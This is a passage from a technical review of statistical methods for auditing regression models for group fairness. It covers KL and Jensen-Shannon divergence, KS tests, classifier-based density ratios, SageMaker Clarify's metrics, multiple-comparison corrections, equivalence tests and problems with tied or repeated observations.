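JS is a special case of mutual information, which measures how much a person's output reveals about their group. For output S and group A it is

I(S; A) = Σ P(s, a) ln(P(s, a)/(P(s)P(a)))

with an integral over s for continuous outputs. The joint probability P(s, a) equals P(a)P(s|a), so P(a) cancels inside the logarithm and the expression becomes

I(S; A) = Σ P(a) × KL(P_a‖P_pooled)

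where P_a is the distribution of outputs in group a and P_pooled is the distribution for everyone. Mutual information is therefore an average of each group's KL from the pooled distribution, weighted by the size of the group. With two groups of equal size, the pooled distribution is M and mutual information equals JS.

This form summarizes any number of groups in one figure, but the weights can mask a large difference in a small group. If a group makes up 1% of customers, even a KL divergence of 2 from the pooled distribution adds only 0.02 to the total.

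*Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan, 2020) divides mutual information by its maximum possible value, the entropy of the group labels, −Σ P(a) ln P(a). The result ranges from 0, when outputs are unrelated to group, to 1, when the output identifies the group with certainty. For the 2,000 credit limits, it is 0.014/0.693, or about 2%.

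### Density ratios from a classifier

Steinberg and colleagues wanted to avoid estimating densities at all. They instead train a classifier, separate from the model under audit, to predict a person's group from the output. By Bayes' theorem,

p(s|A=1)/p(s|A=0) = [P(A=1|s)/P(A=0|s)] × [P(A=0)/P(A=1)]

Suppose 300 of 1,000 customers are women and the classifier gives a customer with an $8,000 limit a 50% chance of being a woman. The first bracket is 1 and the second is 700/300, so an $8,000 limit is 2.3 times as common among women as among men. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the women gives an estimate of KL(women‖men).

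Steinberg and colleagues use the classifier to estimate the average ratio over everyone and the normalised mutual information. They tested both measures on 1,000 simulated people. For a score unrelated to group, the average ratio was 1.03 and the mutual information was −0.003, where the true values are 1 and 0. When the two groups' scores had different means, the measures rose to 4.49 and 0.27. When only the variances differed, they were 1.17 and 0.08, so the method can detect differences that a comparison of averages would miss.

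Estimating KL with a poor classifier can make a biased model look fair. If the classifier can't predict group from output, either the outputs are unrelated to group or the classifier is the wrong kind, and Steinberg and colleagues concede that the two are hard to tell apart. For the groups with equal means and standard deviations of 2 and 1, the probability of belonging to the wider group rises with distance from the mean on both sides. A plain logistic regression can only make that probability rise or fall steadily with the score, so with enough data it would give everyone the same probability, and the KL estimate would be 0 instead of 0.81. Steinberg and colleagues used a more flexible version that can fit such curves.

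### Do density-ratio estimates agree?

In *On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks*, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2024) checked whether measures of statistical parity rank models in the same order. They trained 22 models on each of three tasks: predicting law students' grades, crime rates in US communities and insurance costs. They defined groups by race in the first two tasks and by gender in the third. They scored every model with four measures, including the KS distance and the average density ratio, and calculated the Spearman correlation between each pair of measures. The correlation is 1 when two measures rank the models identically and −1 when the rankings are reversed.

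The density ratio agreed well with the other three measures on the law data (0.95 to 0.97), less well on the crime data (0.71 to 0.83) and poorly on the insurance data (0.22 to 0.44). The KS distance and the measure from Agarwal and colleagues agreed at 0.90 or better throughout, but this is less reassuring because, with two groups, one measure is almost exactly a fixed multiple of the other.

In a 2025 follow-up, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, the same researchers kept the 22 models and three tasks but changed the classifier behind the density ratio. These are the correlations for statistical parity:

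| Classifiers compared | Law grades | Crime | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic and ridge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Logistic and Gaussian kernel | 0.84 | 0.11 | −0.49 |
| Logistic and polynomial kernel | 0.15 | −0.35 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian kernel and polynomial kernel | 0.10 | −0.58 | −0.67 |

Ridge is logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty changes little when the output is the only input, so ridge's perfect agreement with logistic regression is not independent support. The kernel classifiers can fit curves, and their results differ from logistic regression's and from each other's. On the insurance data, the two kernel versions produce rankings that are closer to opposite than identical. Methods that fit the ratio directly, without a classifier, did not resolve the disagreement.

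Almajed and colleagues trace part of the problem to probabilities close to 1. With groups of equal size, raising one person's predicted probability from 0.9990 to 0.9999 raises that person's ratio from 999 to 9,999. For one model on the crime data, the classifier gave 112 communities a probability above 0.999, and the average ratio was 79.78. Capping the probabilities at 0.999 reduced the average to 46.17, a cap of 0.99 reduced it to 8.19, and a cap of 0.9 reduced it to 0.94. The last figure is below 1, the lowest value the true average can take.

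They also built 40 artificial datasets for which they could calculate the true ratio. Each had 1,000 people, half in each group, with normal scores and a gap between the means that grew from 0 to 3.9 standard deviations across the datasets. For gaps below 1, the estimates' correlation with the true ratio averaged 0.94 across five classifiers. For gaps of 3 or more, it averaged 0.66 and was −0.21 for the polynomial kernel. Capping probabilities at 0.99 raised the agreement between the two kernel classifiers from −0.35 to 0.95 on the artificial data with the widest gaps. On the real data, capping left their agreement unchanged for two tasks and worsened it for the third, so extreme probabilities can't be the whole explanation.

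These results are a bigger problem for the average ratio than for KL, which uses the logarithm of the ratio. The change from 999 to 9,999 moves the logarithm only from 6.9 to 9.2. Steinberg and colleagues likewise found mutual information more stable than the average ratio. But the logarithm doesn't help when the classifier can't fit the difference between the groups, so an auditor who uses this method should at least repeat it with a second, more flexible classifier.

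### From a measure to a test

A KL estimate doesn't come with a p-value. As with D, chance pushes a histogram estimate of KL above zero even when the groups have identical distributions. With k bins, none of them sparse, and groups of n and m people, the estimate then averages about (k − 1)(n + m)/(2nm). For ten bins, this is 0.018 with 500 people in each group and 0.09 with 100 in each. An estimate of 0.05 would therefore be strong evidence of a difference with 500 people per group, but no evidence with 100.

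To use the estimate as a test, the auditor needs to know what values to expect when both groups have the same output distribution. For a histogram with well-filled bins, a formula gives a 5% critical value of about 0.034 for ten bins and 500 people in each group. For the other methods, the auditor can shuffle the group labels many times and count how often the shuffled data give an estimate at least as large as the real one. Each shuffled estimate must use the same bins, bandwidth or classifier settings as the original.

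Girhepuje (2023), in *Identifying and Examining Machine Learning Biases on Adult Dataset*, used KL without this step. The study trained models to predict hourly wages from US census records, switched the recorded gender of every person and predicted again. It then compared the predictions before and after the switch, using the KL formula for normal distributions. (The paper gives wages in dollars, but for hourly pay they are more likely cents.)

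| Model | Men's average, before and after | Women's average, before and after | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 903 → 774 | 798 → 898 | 0.136 |
| Random forest (decision trees) | 908 → 771 | 803 → 902 | 0.194 |
| Linear regression | 903 → 758 | 793 → 938 | 0.060 |

KL doesn't show which group a model favours, so the evidence that the models favour men comes from the averages. Girhepuje also concludes from the KL values that the tree-based models learned the gender gap more strongly than linear regression did, but the averages don't support this. Switching gender moved the linear model's average by 145 for both sexes, more than for either tree-based model in the table, yet the linear model has the lowest KL.

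For country of birth, XGBoost's KL was only 0.007, although the switch raised the average prediction for US-born people from 846 to 880. Girhepuje treats this divergence as negligible and warns against judging bias from the averages by eye. But the study excludes hypothesis tests, so it has no statistical basis for calling 0.007 negligible and 0.136 a sign of bias. The comparison also doesn't measure statistical parity, because a model that didn't use gender would have a KL of zero after the switch and could still predict lower wages for women.

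### KL, JS and KS in SageMaker Clarify

Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched SageMaker Clarify, a tool for detecting bias in data and models, in December 2020. It reports metrics named KL, JS and KS, but they compare labels such as "approved" and "refused", not numerical outputs. AWS calls the group that may be at a disadvantage d and the comparison group a. In *Kullback-Leibler Divergence (KL)*, AWS uses the example of a lender that approves 80% of group a and 30% of group d. The three metrics for that lender are:

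| Metric | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| KL | Sum over labels of P_a ln(P_a/P_d) | 0.53 |
| JS | Average KL of each group from the mean of the two | 0.13 |
| KS | Largest difference in the share of any one label | 0.50 |

If the lender instead approved 20% of group a and 70% of group d, all three values would stay the same, although group d would now be favoured. AWS's *Jensen-Shannon Divergence (JS)* defines JS as above, with the same maximum of ln 2.

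AWS's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS)* defines Clarify's KS as the largest gap between two groups' shares of a single label, whereas the usual statistic, D, is the largest gap between their cumulative shares. In the AWS example, a college rejects, waitlists and accepts 40%, 40% and 20% of one group and 20%, 10% and 70% of the other. The largest gap is 0.5, for acceptances, and D also happens to be 0.5. For numerical outputs, the two measures can differ widely. Suppose 100 women all have different limits below $20,000 and 100 men all have different limits above it. D is 1, its maximum. If each limit counted as a label, no label would hold more than 1% of either group, so Clarify's formula would give 0.01.

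Hardt, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon SageMaker Clarify*, suggest using one or more thresholds to turn regression outputs into yes-or-no labels. This makes the metrics usable but brings back the dependence on cut-offs that whole-distribution measures are meant to avoid. When Clarify monitors a deployed model, it resamples the data to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the chosen metric, then checks whether the interval overlaps a range of acceptable values that the user must set. This protects against false alarms from small samples.

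AWS's *Pre-training Bias Metrics* also describes the three metrics as independent of model outputs. They compare the outcomes recorded in the training data, so a good result doesn't show that the model is unbiased. Clarify has eleven other metrics for trained models. According to AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics*, most of them combine counts of correct and incorrect yes-or-no predictions.

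AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. In *Clarify availability change*, it advises users to calculate the same formulas in their own code. An auditor who does this for a regression model should apply KL and JS to the model's outputs instead of the training labels, and replace Clarify's KS with the cumulative version.

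## What does a rejected null hypothesis leave undetermined?

The null hypothesis of a two-group test is that F_A(x) = F_B(x) at every value x. An auditor who rejects it has evidence only that the equality fails for at least one x. With several groups, the auditor can conclude only that the distributions are not all equal. Statisticians call this an omnibus test because it tests for any difference between the distributions without identifying the kind of difference.

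DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, separate a "strong" null hypothesis, that two distributions are identical, from a "weak" one, that a chosen feature such as the mean is equal. Identical distributions have equal means, equal variances and equal shares above any cut-off, so the strong hypothesis amounts to a long list of weak ones. Rejecting it shows that something on the list is false, but the means may still be equal, or the variances. For a regression model's credit limits, these questions remain open:

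- Which groups differ, if the audit covers more than two?
- Which group gets the higher limits?
- Do the groups differ in their average, their spread or the shape of the distribution?
- How large is the difference? (A tiny p-value may only reflect a large sample.)
- Why do the groups differ?

A rejection can't settle the last question because the test uses only the outputs and group labels. If each customer would get the same limit from either of two models, the test gives both models the same p-value, even if one uses sex directly and the other uses only income. DiCiccio and colleagues warn that a test of the strong hypothesis may reject because the groups' characteristics differ, rather than because the model is unfair.

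Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) write in *Local Law 144*, a critique of New York City's rules for auditing hiring software, that after a KS rejection "the model can be assumed to be unfair". This is too strong, because even a perfect model can fail statistical parity. They are more careful about a failure to reject, which they call inconclusive.

Different kinds of disparity can also lead to the same test result. Gursoy and Kakadiaris took five forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases and compared each forecast's errors in US counties with a high share of White residents to its errors in other counties. The Anderson–Darling test rejected equality of the two error distributions at the 1% level for all five forecasts. Follow-up tests found a difference in variance for four of them and a difference in skewness for only one.

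### Equal D, equal KL

Suppose the outputs in a reference group follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. (If scores average 600 with a standard deviation of 100, one unit here is 100 points.) The table compares the reference group with four other normally distributed groups.

| Group | Mean | Standard deviation | D | KL(group‖reference) | Share above +1 | Share above −1 |
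|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 1 | – | – | 16% | 84% |
| Shifted up | +0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 31% | 93% |
| Shifted down | −0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 7% | 69% |
| Much wider | 0 | 2.38 | 0.20 | 1.47 | 34% | 66% |
| Slightly wider | 0 | 1.372 | 0.08 | 0.125 | 23% | 77% |

D is 0.20 for the shifted-up, shifted-down and much wider groups. With samples of 500 people, that gives a p-value below one in 100 million. An auditor who saw only D and the p-value couldn't tell whether the group scored half a standard deviation higher than the reference group, half a standard deviation lower, or the same on average but with many more very high and very low scores.

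KL separates the much wider group from the shifted ones, but it is 0.125 for the shifted-up, shifted-down and slightly wider groups. Reporting D as well helps a little, since a D of 0.20 with a KL of 0.125 rules out both of the wider groups in this table, but the two values together still don't distinguish a shift up from a shift down.

For the two wider groups, which one is ahead depends on the cut-off. New York first proposed comparing groups' mean scores, then their shares above the overall median, and Filippi and colleagues show that neither measure differs between groups like these. With enough data, a KS test would detect the difference between their distributions, but the rejection could not identify a disadvantaged group.

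### Why the two measures rank the groups differently

D is the largest gap between the two groups' CDFs, measured at a single cut-off. For the much wider group, this gap occurs 1.45 units above the mean, where the CDF is 0.93 for the reference group and 0.73 for the wider one. There is an equal gap 1.45 units below the mean. D does not depend on how far the outputs lie beyond the cut-off. Because both groups have the same median, D cannot exceed 0.5, however wide one group becomes.

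KL has no such limit, and as one group gets much wider, its KL from the reference group grows roughly with the square of its standard deviation. About 21% of the much wider group's outputs lie more than three units from the mean, compared with 0.3% of the reference group's. These outputs account for 93% of the KL of 1.47. Five units from the mean, an output is about 12,000 times as common in the wider group, and KL averages the logarithm of this ratio over all the wider group's outputs.

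The shifted-up and slightly wider groups have the same KL, but D is more than twice as large for the shifted-up group. That group has too few people among the low outputs and too many among the high ones. As the cut-off rises, the shortage at the low end accumulates into one large gap. The wider group has too many people at the bottom, too few in the middle and too many at the top. The surplus at the bottom opens a gap, which the shortage in the middle closes and then reverses. *Statistical Description of Data* (2007), a chapter of the handbook *Numerical Recipes*, rates the KS test as good at detecting shifts, especially in the median, but not always so good at detecting differences in spread.

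Pinsker's inequality implies that D can't exceed √(KL/2), so a KL of 0.125 rules out a D above 0.25. But a small D puts no upper limit on KL. In the earlier example of 2,000 credit limits, D was only 0.04 while KL(men‖women) was infinite.

### Reversing or stretching the scale

In general, as in these examples, D and KL stay the same when an auditor replaces every output x, in both groups, with T(x), where T is any strictly monotone function (one that always rises or always falls as x rises).

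For D, take a rising T first. Everyone at or below x ends up at or below T(x), so P(T(X) ≤ T(x)) = P(X ≤ x). Each gap between the CDFs moves to a new place on the axis and keeps its size. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, list this among the basic properties of the KS distance. If T falls instead, everyone at or above x ends up at or below T(x). For continuous outputs each CDF therefore turns into one minus its old value, and the gap becomes

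(1 − F_A) − (1 − F_B) = −(F_A − F_B)

Every gap changes its sign and keeps its size. D takes the absolute value, so it stays the same.

For KL, the transformation T divides both densities by the same factor, so at the new value T(x) the density is p(x)/|T′(x)| in one group and q(x)/|T′(x)| in the other, where T′ is the slope of T. The factor cancels in the ratio, so each person's log ratio stays the same, and so does the average. *The Optimal 'AND'* (2020) sets out this change of variables. *On the Kullback-Leibler divergence between location-scale densities* (2019) notes that the result holds for any smooth one-to-one transformation with a smooth inverse, including those that reverse the order of the values.

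D and KL divergence can't be used to determine which group scored higher, because reversing the scale changes neither of them. In the example of ten applicants, group B scored higher than group A at every rank, and D was 0.4. Suppose a second model gives each applicant 100 minus that score, and a high score is still good. Group A gets 40, 45, 49, 52 and 58, and group B gets 30, 37, 42, 46 and 50. Group A is now ahead at every rank, but D is still 0.4. Any rule for working out which group is ahead from D, KL or both would give the same answer for both models, so it would be wrong for one of them.

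A similar argument, using logarithms, works for the moments. Suppose women and men both have a median credit limit of $20,000, and the logarithms of their limits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 for women and 0.686 for men.

| | Women, log scale | Men, log scale | Women, dollars | Men, dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.90 | 9.90 | 22,700 | 25,300 |
| Standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.69 | 12,100 | 19,600 |
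| Skewness | 0 | 0 | 1.75 | 2.79 |

On the log scale, the groups differ only in spread. In dollars, they also differ in mean and skewness, with men averaging about $2,600 more. D is 0.08 and KL(men‖women) is 0.125 on both scales, so we can't tell from these two values whether the means differ.

KL calculated from bands doesn't depend on the order of the outputs. If the lowest and highest bands in the earlier table of invented credit limits swap percentages, women, rather than men, are ahead at every cut-off between bands. KL(women‖men) is still 0.127, because the sum contains the same four terms.

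An auditor can learn more with extra assumptions. If both distributions are known to be normal with the same standard deviation, a D of 0.20 implies that their means differ by half a standard deviation. Even then, the auditor can't tell from D which group has the higher mean.

### The sign inside the KS calculation

Before taking the absolute value, KS software calculates F_A − F_B at each output. This difference has a location and a sign, and the sign might be read as a direction. SciPy's *ks_2samp*, a widely used routine for the two-sample KS test, returns both along with D and the p-value. For the ten applicants, with group A entered first, the sign is +1.

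A KS analysis can reveal a direction, but the sign is easy to misread. A value of +1 means that group A's CDF is higher at the point where the two CDFs differ most. A larger share of group A is therefore at or below that point, which usually means that group A has lower scores. SciPy's one-sided options also refer to the CDFs, not to the outputs themselves.

A single sign can also mislead an auditor. For the much wider group in the table, the gaps above and below the mean have equal size and opposite signs. In a real sample, chance makes one gap slightly larger, so the reported sign is as likely to be +1 as −1.

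Keeping the whole set of signed gaps is more useful. Goldman and Kaplan (2017), in *Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values*, point out that a standard test gives only a yes-or-no result on whether two distributions are identical, and show that the KS test can also support a claim about where they differ. The auditor compares the gap at every value with the usual critical value and rejects equality wherever the gap is larger. The chance of even one false rejection stays at or below 5% because, at values where the two populations agree, the sample gap is due to chance alone, and the critical value already allows for the largest chance gap anywhere in the range.

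With 500 people in each group, the critical value is 0.086. If the sample gaps matched the true ones in the table, the auditor would find:

| Group | Where the gap exceeds 0.086 | Which group has the larger share above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted up | −1.05 to 1.55 | Shifted-up group |
| Shifted down | −1.55 to 1.05 | Reference group |
| Much wider | −3.24 to −0.39 | Reference group |
| Much wider | 0.39 to 3.24 | Much wider group |

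This separates three cases that have the same D, though the signs alone aren't enough to decide who is worse off. Published results usually omit the signs. Feng and colleagues define their disparity measure with the absolute value, and AWS gives its own version of KS as a number from 0 to 1, so readers can't recover the direction from such results.

The Anderson–Darling test squares the gaps between two cumulative distributions, which removes their signs, so a rejection doesn't show the direction of the difference. Goldman and Kaplan note that neither this test nor the Cramér–von Mises test can identify where two distributions differ. An auditor who uses Anderson–Darling therefore has to look separately for where the groups' outputs differ.

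KL has signed terms too, but a positive log ratio means that an output is more common in the first group, whether that output is high or low. In *Measure of gap and inequalities in basic education students proficiencies*, Soares, Rodrigues and Delgado (2018) used KL to compare the test scores of Brazilian pupils. Because KL is never negative, it couldn't show whether a group of pupils was above or below the reference distribution. To get the sign, they found the rank that each pupil would have in the reference distribution and checked whether the average rank was above or below the middle.

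Using the average rank to give KL a sign is sensible when one group is clearly ahead. But the much wider group's average rank is exactly in the middle, so its KL of 1.47 has no sign. In a sample, chance would again determine the sign.

### Three or more groups

When a test covers several groups, a rejection also leaves open which of them differ. With three groups, there are four possible patterns, since any one group may differ from two identical ones, or all three may differ from each other. With five groups, there are 51. The k-sample Anderson–Darling statistic sums contributions from all groups, so the total doesn't identify the group responsible. *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) uses a version of D that is the largest KS distance over all pairs of groups. Computing it identifies the pair that is furthest apart, but a reader given only the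 value of D can't tell which pair that is.

Hiring data show how much a rejection can leave undetermined. Filippi and colleagues analysed ten models that a recruitment company had trained to score candidates from 0 to 100, using data on 77,460 people. For two of the models, the table gives the share of each ethnic group that scored at or above the overall median, divided by the highest group's share.

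| Group | Predictor 2 | Predictor 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Black | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Hispanic/Latino | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Two or more ethnicities | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| White | 0.88 | 0.87 |

With this many candidates, a k-sample test would very probably reject equality for both predictors, even though Black candidates have the highest share under predictor 2 and the lowest under predictor 3.

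The auditor can test each pair of groups to find out which ones differ. Five groups make ten pairs, and if all five have the same distribution, ten tests at the 5% level produce 0.5 false alarms on average. The auditor therefore needs a stricter threshold. The simplest option, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's 1979 method gives the same protection against false alarms and rejects at least as often.

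Holm's method puts the p-values in order, from smallest to largest. With m tests, the auditor compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Here is an invented example with KS tests on four groups of 500 people:

| Pair | D | p-value | Holm threshold | Equality rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White | 0.120 | 0.0015 | 0.05/6 = 0.0083 | Yes |
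| Black and Asian | 0.110 | 0.0047 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | Yes |
| Black and Hispanic | 0.104 | 0.0090 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| Hispanic and White | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | No |
| Asian and Hispanic | 0.036 | 0.90 | – | No |
| Asian and White | 0.030 | 0.98 | – | No |

The tests detect a difference in only three pairs, all of which include Black customers. The Bonferroni correction would have used a significance threshold of 0.0083 for every pair and missed the difference between Black and Hispanic customers.

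The looser thresholds still keep the chance of any false rejection at or below 5%. Suppose m₀ of the m pairs have equal distributions. The auditor can make at most m − m₀ correct rejections before the first false one, so the threshold at that point is at most 0.05/m₀. The chance that at least one of the m₀ p-values falls below 0.05/m₀ is at most m₀ × 0.05/m₀, or 5%. Further false rejections don't change whether an error has occurred.

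The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every test in the follow-up. Gursoy and Kakadiaris recommend following a rejection by comparing the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis for every pair of groups. With five groups that makes 40 tests, so Holm's first threshold would be 0.05/40, or 0.00125.

Pairwise tests don't always single out one group. Suppose three groups of 500 have evenly spaced scores, with a D of 0.07 between neighbours and 0.14 between the outer two. Only the outer pair passes Holm's threshold. Since those two groups differ, the middle group must differ from at least one of them, but the tests don't show which. A k-sample test can also reject when no pairwise test does, because it combines evidence from all the groups, while each pairwise test uses only two and faces a stricter threshold. The auditor then has evidence that the groups are not all alike but can't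 say which ones differ.

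## How do sample size and data structure affect the verdict?

A KS test rejects when D exceeds a critical value that shrinks as the groups grow, so the same gap can pass in a small audit and fail in a large one. The critical values in the table come from the large-sample formula. The last column assumes normally distributed risk scores with a standard deviation of 100 points and groups that differ only in their mean.

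| People in each group | 5% critical value of D | Gap between means that gives this D |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.272 | 70 points |
| 500 | 0.086 | 22 points |
| 50,000 | 0.0086 | 2 points |

Suppose a lender's cut-off approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women in a sample, and no other cut-off gives a larger gap. The KS statistic D is then 0.20, and the approval rates fail the four-fifths rule. With 50 people in each group, the p-value is 0.27. With 50,000 in each group, a largest gap of one point, between approval rates of 60% and 59%, would give a p-value of 0.013. An auditor who looked only at p-values would flag the one-point gap but not the 20-point gap.

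Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, warned about both mistakes. Gursoy and Kakadiaris's audit of COVID-19 forecasts illustrates the large-sample problem. Each forecast had at least 44,000 predictions, and they concede that most of the significant differences in variance were small and might not matter. For the combined forecast, the standard deviation of the percentage errors was 33% in one group of counties and 36% in the other.

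The size of the smaller group limits what the test can detect. If an auditor compares 50 Black applicants with 50,000 White applicants, the critical value is 0.19, and adding more White applicants would barely lower it. The test is therefore weakest for small minorities, even when the lender has plenty of data overall.

### Does a non-significant result mean that a model is fair?

Gursoy and Kakadiaris treat a failure to reject as a finding of fairness, while Filippi and colleagues call it inconclusive. Gursoy and Kakadiaris also argue that their method works well with small samples, because ten people are enough to produce a p-value below 0.01. But with five people in each group, a p-value that low requires everyone in one group to score above everyone in the other, so their rule would count any smaller disparity as fair.

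Li and colleagues also read p-values this way, although their test compares means rather than distributions. They trained models to predict Portuguese pupils' final grades, on a scale from 0 to 20, and called every model for mathematics "statistically fair" because its p-value was above 0.05. One of those models predicted grades 0.17 points higher for girls than for boys (p = 0.08). A model for Portuguese-language grades failed the test with a gap of only 0.07 points (p = 0.01).

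To see what a non-significant KS result can hide, suppose an auditor has 500 people in each group and finds a D of 0.05. The p-value is 0.56, so the test doesn't come close to rejecting. The auditor can then ask how large the true gap could be, using the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a sample CDF is likely to stray from the true one:

P(largest error in the sample CDF > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

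Setting the right-hand side to 0.025 with n = 500 gives ε = 0.066. Each group's true CDF therefore lies within 0.066 of its sample CDF everywhere with at least 97.5% confidence, and this holds for both groups at once with at least 95% confidence. In the worst case, the two errors add to the observed gap, so the true D could be as large as 0.05 + 0.066 + 0.066, or about 0.18.

This limit is conservative, because the largest errors in the two groups will rarely fall at the same cut-off and in opposite directions. If the true distributions are close, the auditor can use the critical value of 0.086 as a rough margin, which gives a limit of about 0.14. Even a 14-point gap could mean approval rates of 60% and 46%, which fail the four-fifths rule. The data are compatible with both no gap and a serious one, so Filippi and colleagues are right about this case.

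"Inconclusive" is too pessimistic for very large samples, though. These three audits have almost the same p-value:

| People in each group | Observed D | p-value | Upper limit for the true D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 50,000 | 0.005 | 0.56 | 0.018 |

With 50,000 people in each group, the auditor can be confident from the upper limit that no cut-off separates the groups' pass rates by more than about two percentage points. The p-value alone doesn't distinguish this audit from the one with 50 people.

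### Testing whether the gap is small enough

An equivalence test starts from the opposite null hypothesis, that the gap is at least as large as some tolerance. The model passes only if the data provide strong evidence that the gap is smaller. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, adopt a version called TOST ("two one-sided tests"), which drug regulators use to check that two medicines have equivalent effects. They apply it to differences in average price and allow three verdicts:

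- **Pass:** the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance.
- **Fail:** the whole interval lies outside it.
- **Insufficient information:** the interval crosses the boundary.

An auditor can apply the same rule to D by using the confidence bands. In the example with 500 people per group, the true D lies between 0 and 0.18. With a tolerance of 0.10, the verdict is "insufficient information", whereas the ordinary KS test would have passed the model. Even if the two groups' outputs had identical distributions, an auditor would typically need about 1,750 people in each group to bring the upper limit below 0.10 and pass the model. A tolerance of 0.05 would require about 7,000 in each group.

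Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, also set a tolerance but put the burden of proof on the auditor. Their null hypothesis is that the gap lies within the tolerance, so the auditor needs strong evidence to declare a violation, and uncertainty favors the model. In the example above, an auditor following Huang and Hooker could not pass the model, while one following this approach could not declare a violation from the same data.

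Tang and colleagues recommend this strict standard for formal findings, where a false accusation would do serious harm. For early warnings, they offer tests that catch more violations but raise more false alarms when the gap is near the tolerance. Huang and Hooker argue that the firm should bear the burden of proof because it controls the system. That seems reasonable for a lender seeking a certificate of compliance, but a regulator seeking to impose a fine should meet the stricter standard.

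A tolerance on D also misses some disparities. *Similarity of samples and trimming* (2012) describes a KS-based test of whether D is within a tolerance, but warns that two distributions can be close in D and far apart in total variation, the largest difference between the shares of each group's outputs that fall in any one set. In one of its examples, D is 0.1 and the total variation is 0.2. This matters if a lender makes offers only to people within a band of scores, because the share of each group inside the band can differ by up to twice D.

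### Where does the tolerance come from?

Statistics can't determine how much disparity is acceptable. Filippi and colleagues use a threshold of 0.8, by analogy with the four-fifths rule, and acknowledge that there is no perfect way to choose one. Huang and Hooker take their tolerances from regulatory proposals and concede that these still need to be justified by the harm to consumers.

Their own results show how much the choice matters. They analysed the annual premiums that 34 Illinois car insurers quoted for one standard driver in 923 zip codes. An insurer passed only if its average prices in mostly minority zip codes and comparable white ones differed by no more than $18.51 (5% of the average premium) and the ratio of the two prices was between 0.80 and 1.25. All 34 insurers failed, but Garrison, which had the smallest gap, would have passed comfortably under the ratio rule alone, since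 it charged about 9% more ($34 a year) in minority zip codes.

The 5% limit is provisional. Huang and Hooker took it from the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, a 2023 proposal for life insurance. In its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*, the Division acknowledged that it had not yet adopted rules for the required testing. It therefore waived the requirement to describe such tests in the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, according to ResourcePro's *The Colorado Division of Insurance Suspends Certain Data Testing Requirements*.

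*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026), which develops equivalence tests for whole distributions, proposes using the data to set the margin at the smallest difference the test could detect with a chosen level of power. This guarantees a workable test, but it's a poor basis for a fairness standard because a firm with less data would get a larger margin. The auditor should fix any tolerance before looking at the results, as Huang and Hooker require. Otherwise, an auditor who has seen D can choose a tolerance that produces the desired verdict.

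### Tied and rounded outputs

The standard KS p-value assumes that no two outputs are equal, but many models produce ties by rounding their outputs or assigning people to a few tiers.

Suppose a model gives every customer a limit of either $5,000 or $10,000. The two CDFs can then differ only between those values, so a gap can arise by chance in only one place. The standard critical value is too high for this case because it allows for chance gaps across the whole range. With 500 people in each group and half of all customers on each limit, the nominal 5% test would raise a false alarm less than 1% of the time.

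It would also miss real differences. If 268 women and 232 men get the lower limit, D is 0.072 and the standard p-value is 0.15. Comparing D with its values after shuffling the group labels gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is more accurate because shuffling leaves the ties in place. Rounding to whole numbers on a scale of 0 to 100 usually matters much less, but shuffling works there too.

Ties can also make D wrong unless the auditor counts everyone who shares a score before calculating the gap at that score. If all customers had the same limit and a program recalculated the gap after each customer, counting women first, it would report a D of 1 instead of 0.

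### Repeated observations

The standard p-value also assumes that the rows are independent. Suppose a bank scores the same 50 women and 50 men every month for ten months, and the scores hardly change. The file has 500 rows for each group but only 50 people in each. If D is 0.20, a KS test on all the rows gives a p-value below one in 100 million, while a test with one row per person gives 0.27.

The COVID-19 audit has 44,000 or more predictions per forecast but covers at most 3,142 counties, so the same county appears in many different weeks. If a forecast keeps underpredicting for one county, those errors are not independent. For a KS test on 44,000 predictions, the 5% critical value would be 0.015 if every error were independent and about 0.06 if each county's errors were the same every week. The right value lies between these, and Gursoy and Kakadiaris don't adjust for the repetition, so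 their p-values probably overstate the evidence.

One remedy is to reduce the data to one value per person or county, such as the average error. Another is to keep all the rows but shuffle the labels of whole counties, so that a county's predictions stay together. Huang and Hooker's 31,382 rows contain every zip code 34 times, once for each insurer. They avoid this form of repetition by testing each insurer separately.

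### Matched prompts

Auditors of language models often send the same prompt twice, changing only the name. A model might score the same 50 job applications under a woman's name and then under a man's. The two sets of scores are not independent samples, because a strong application will score well under both names.

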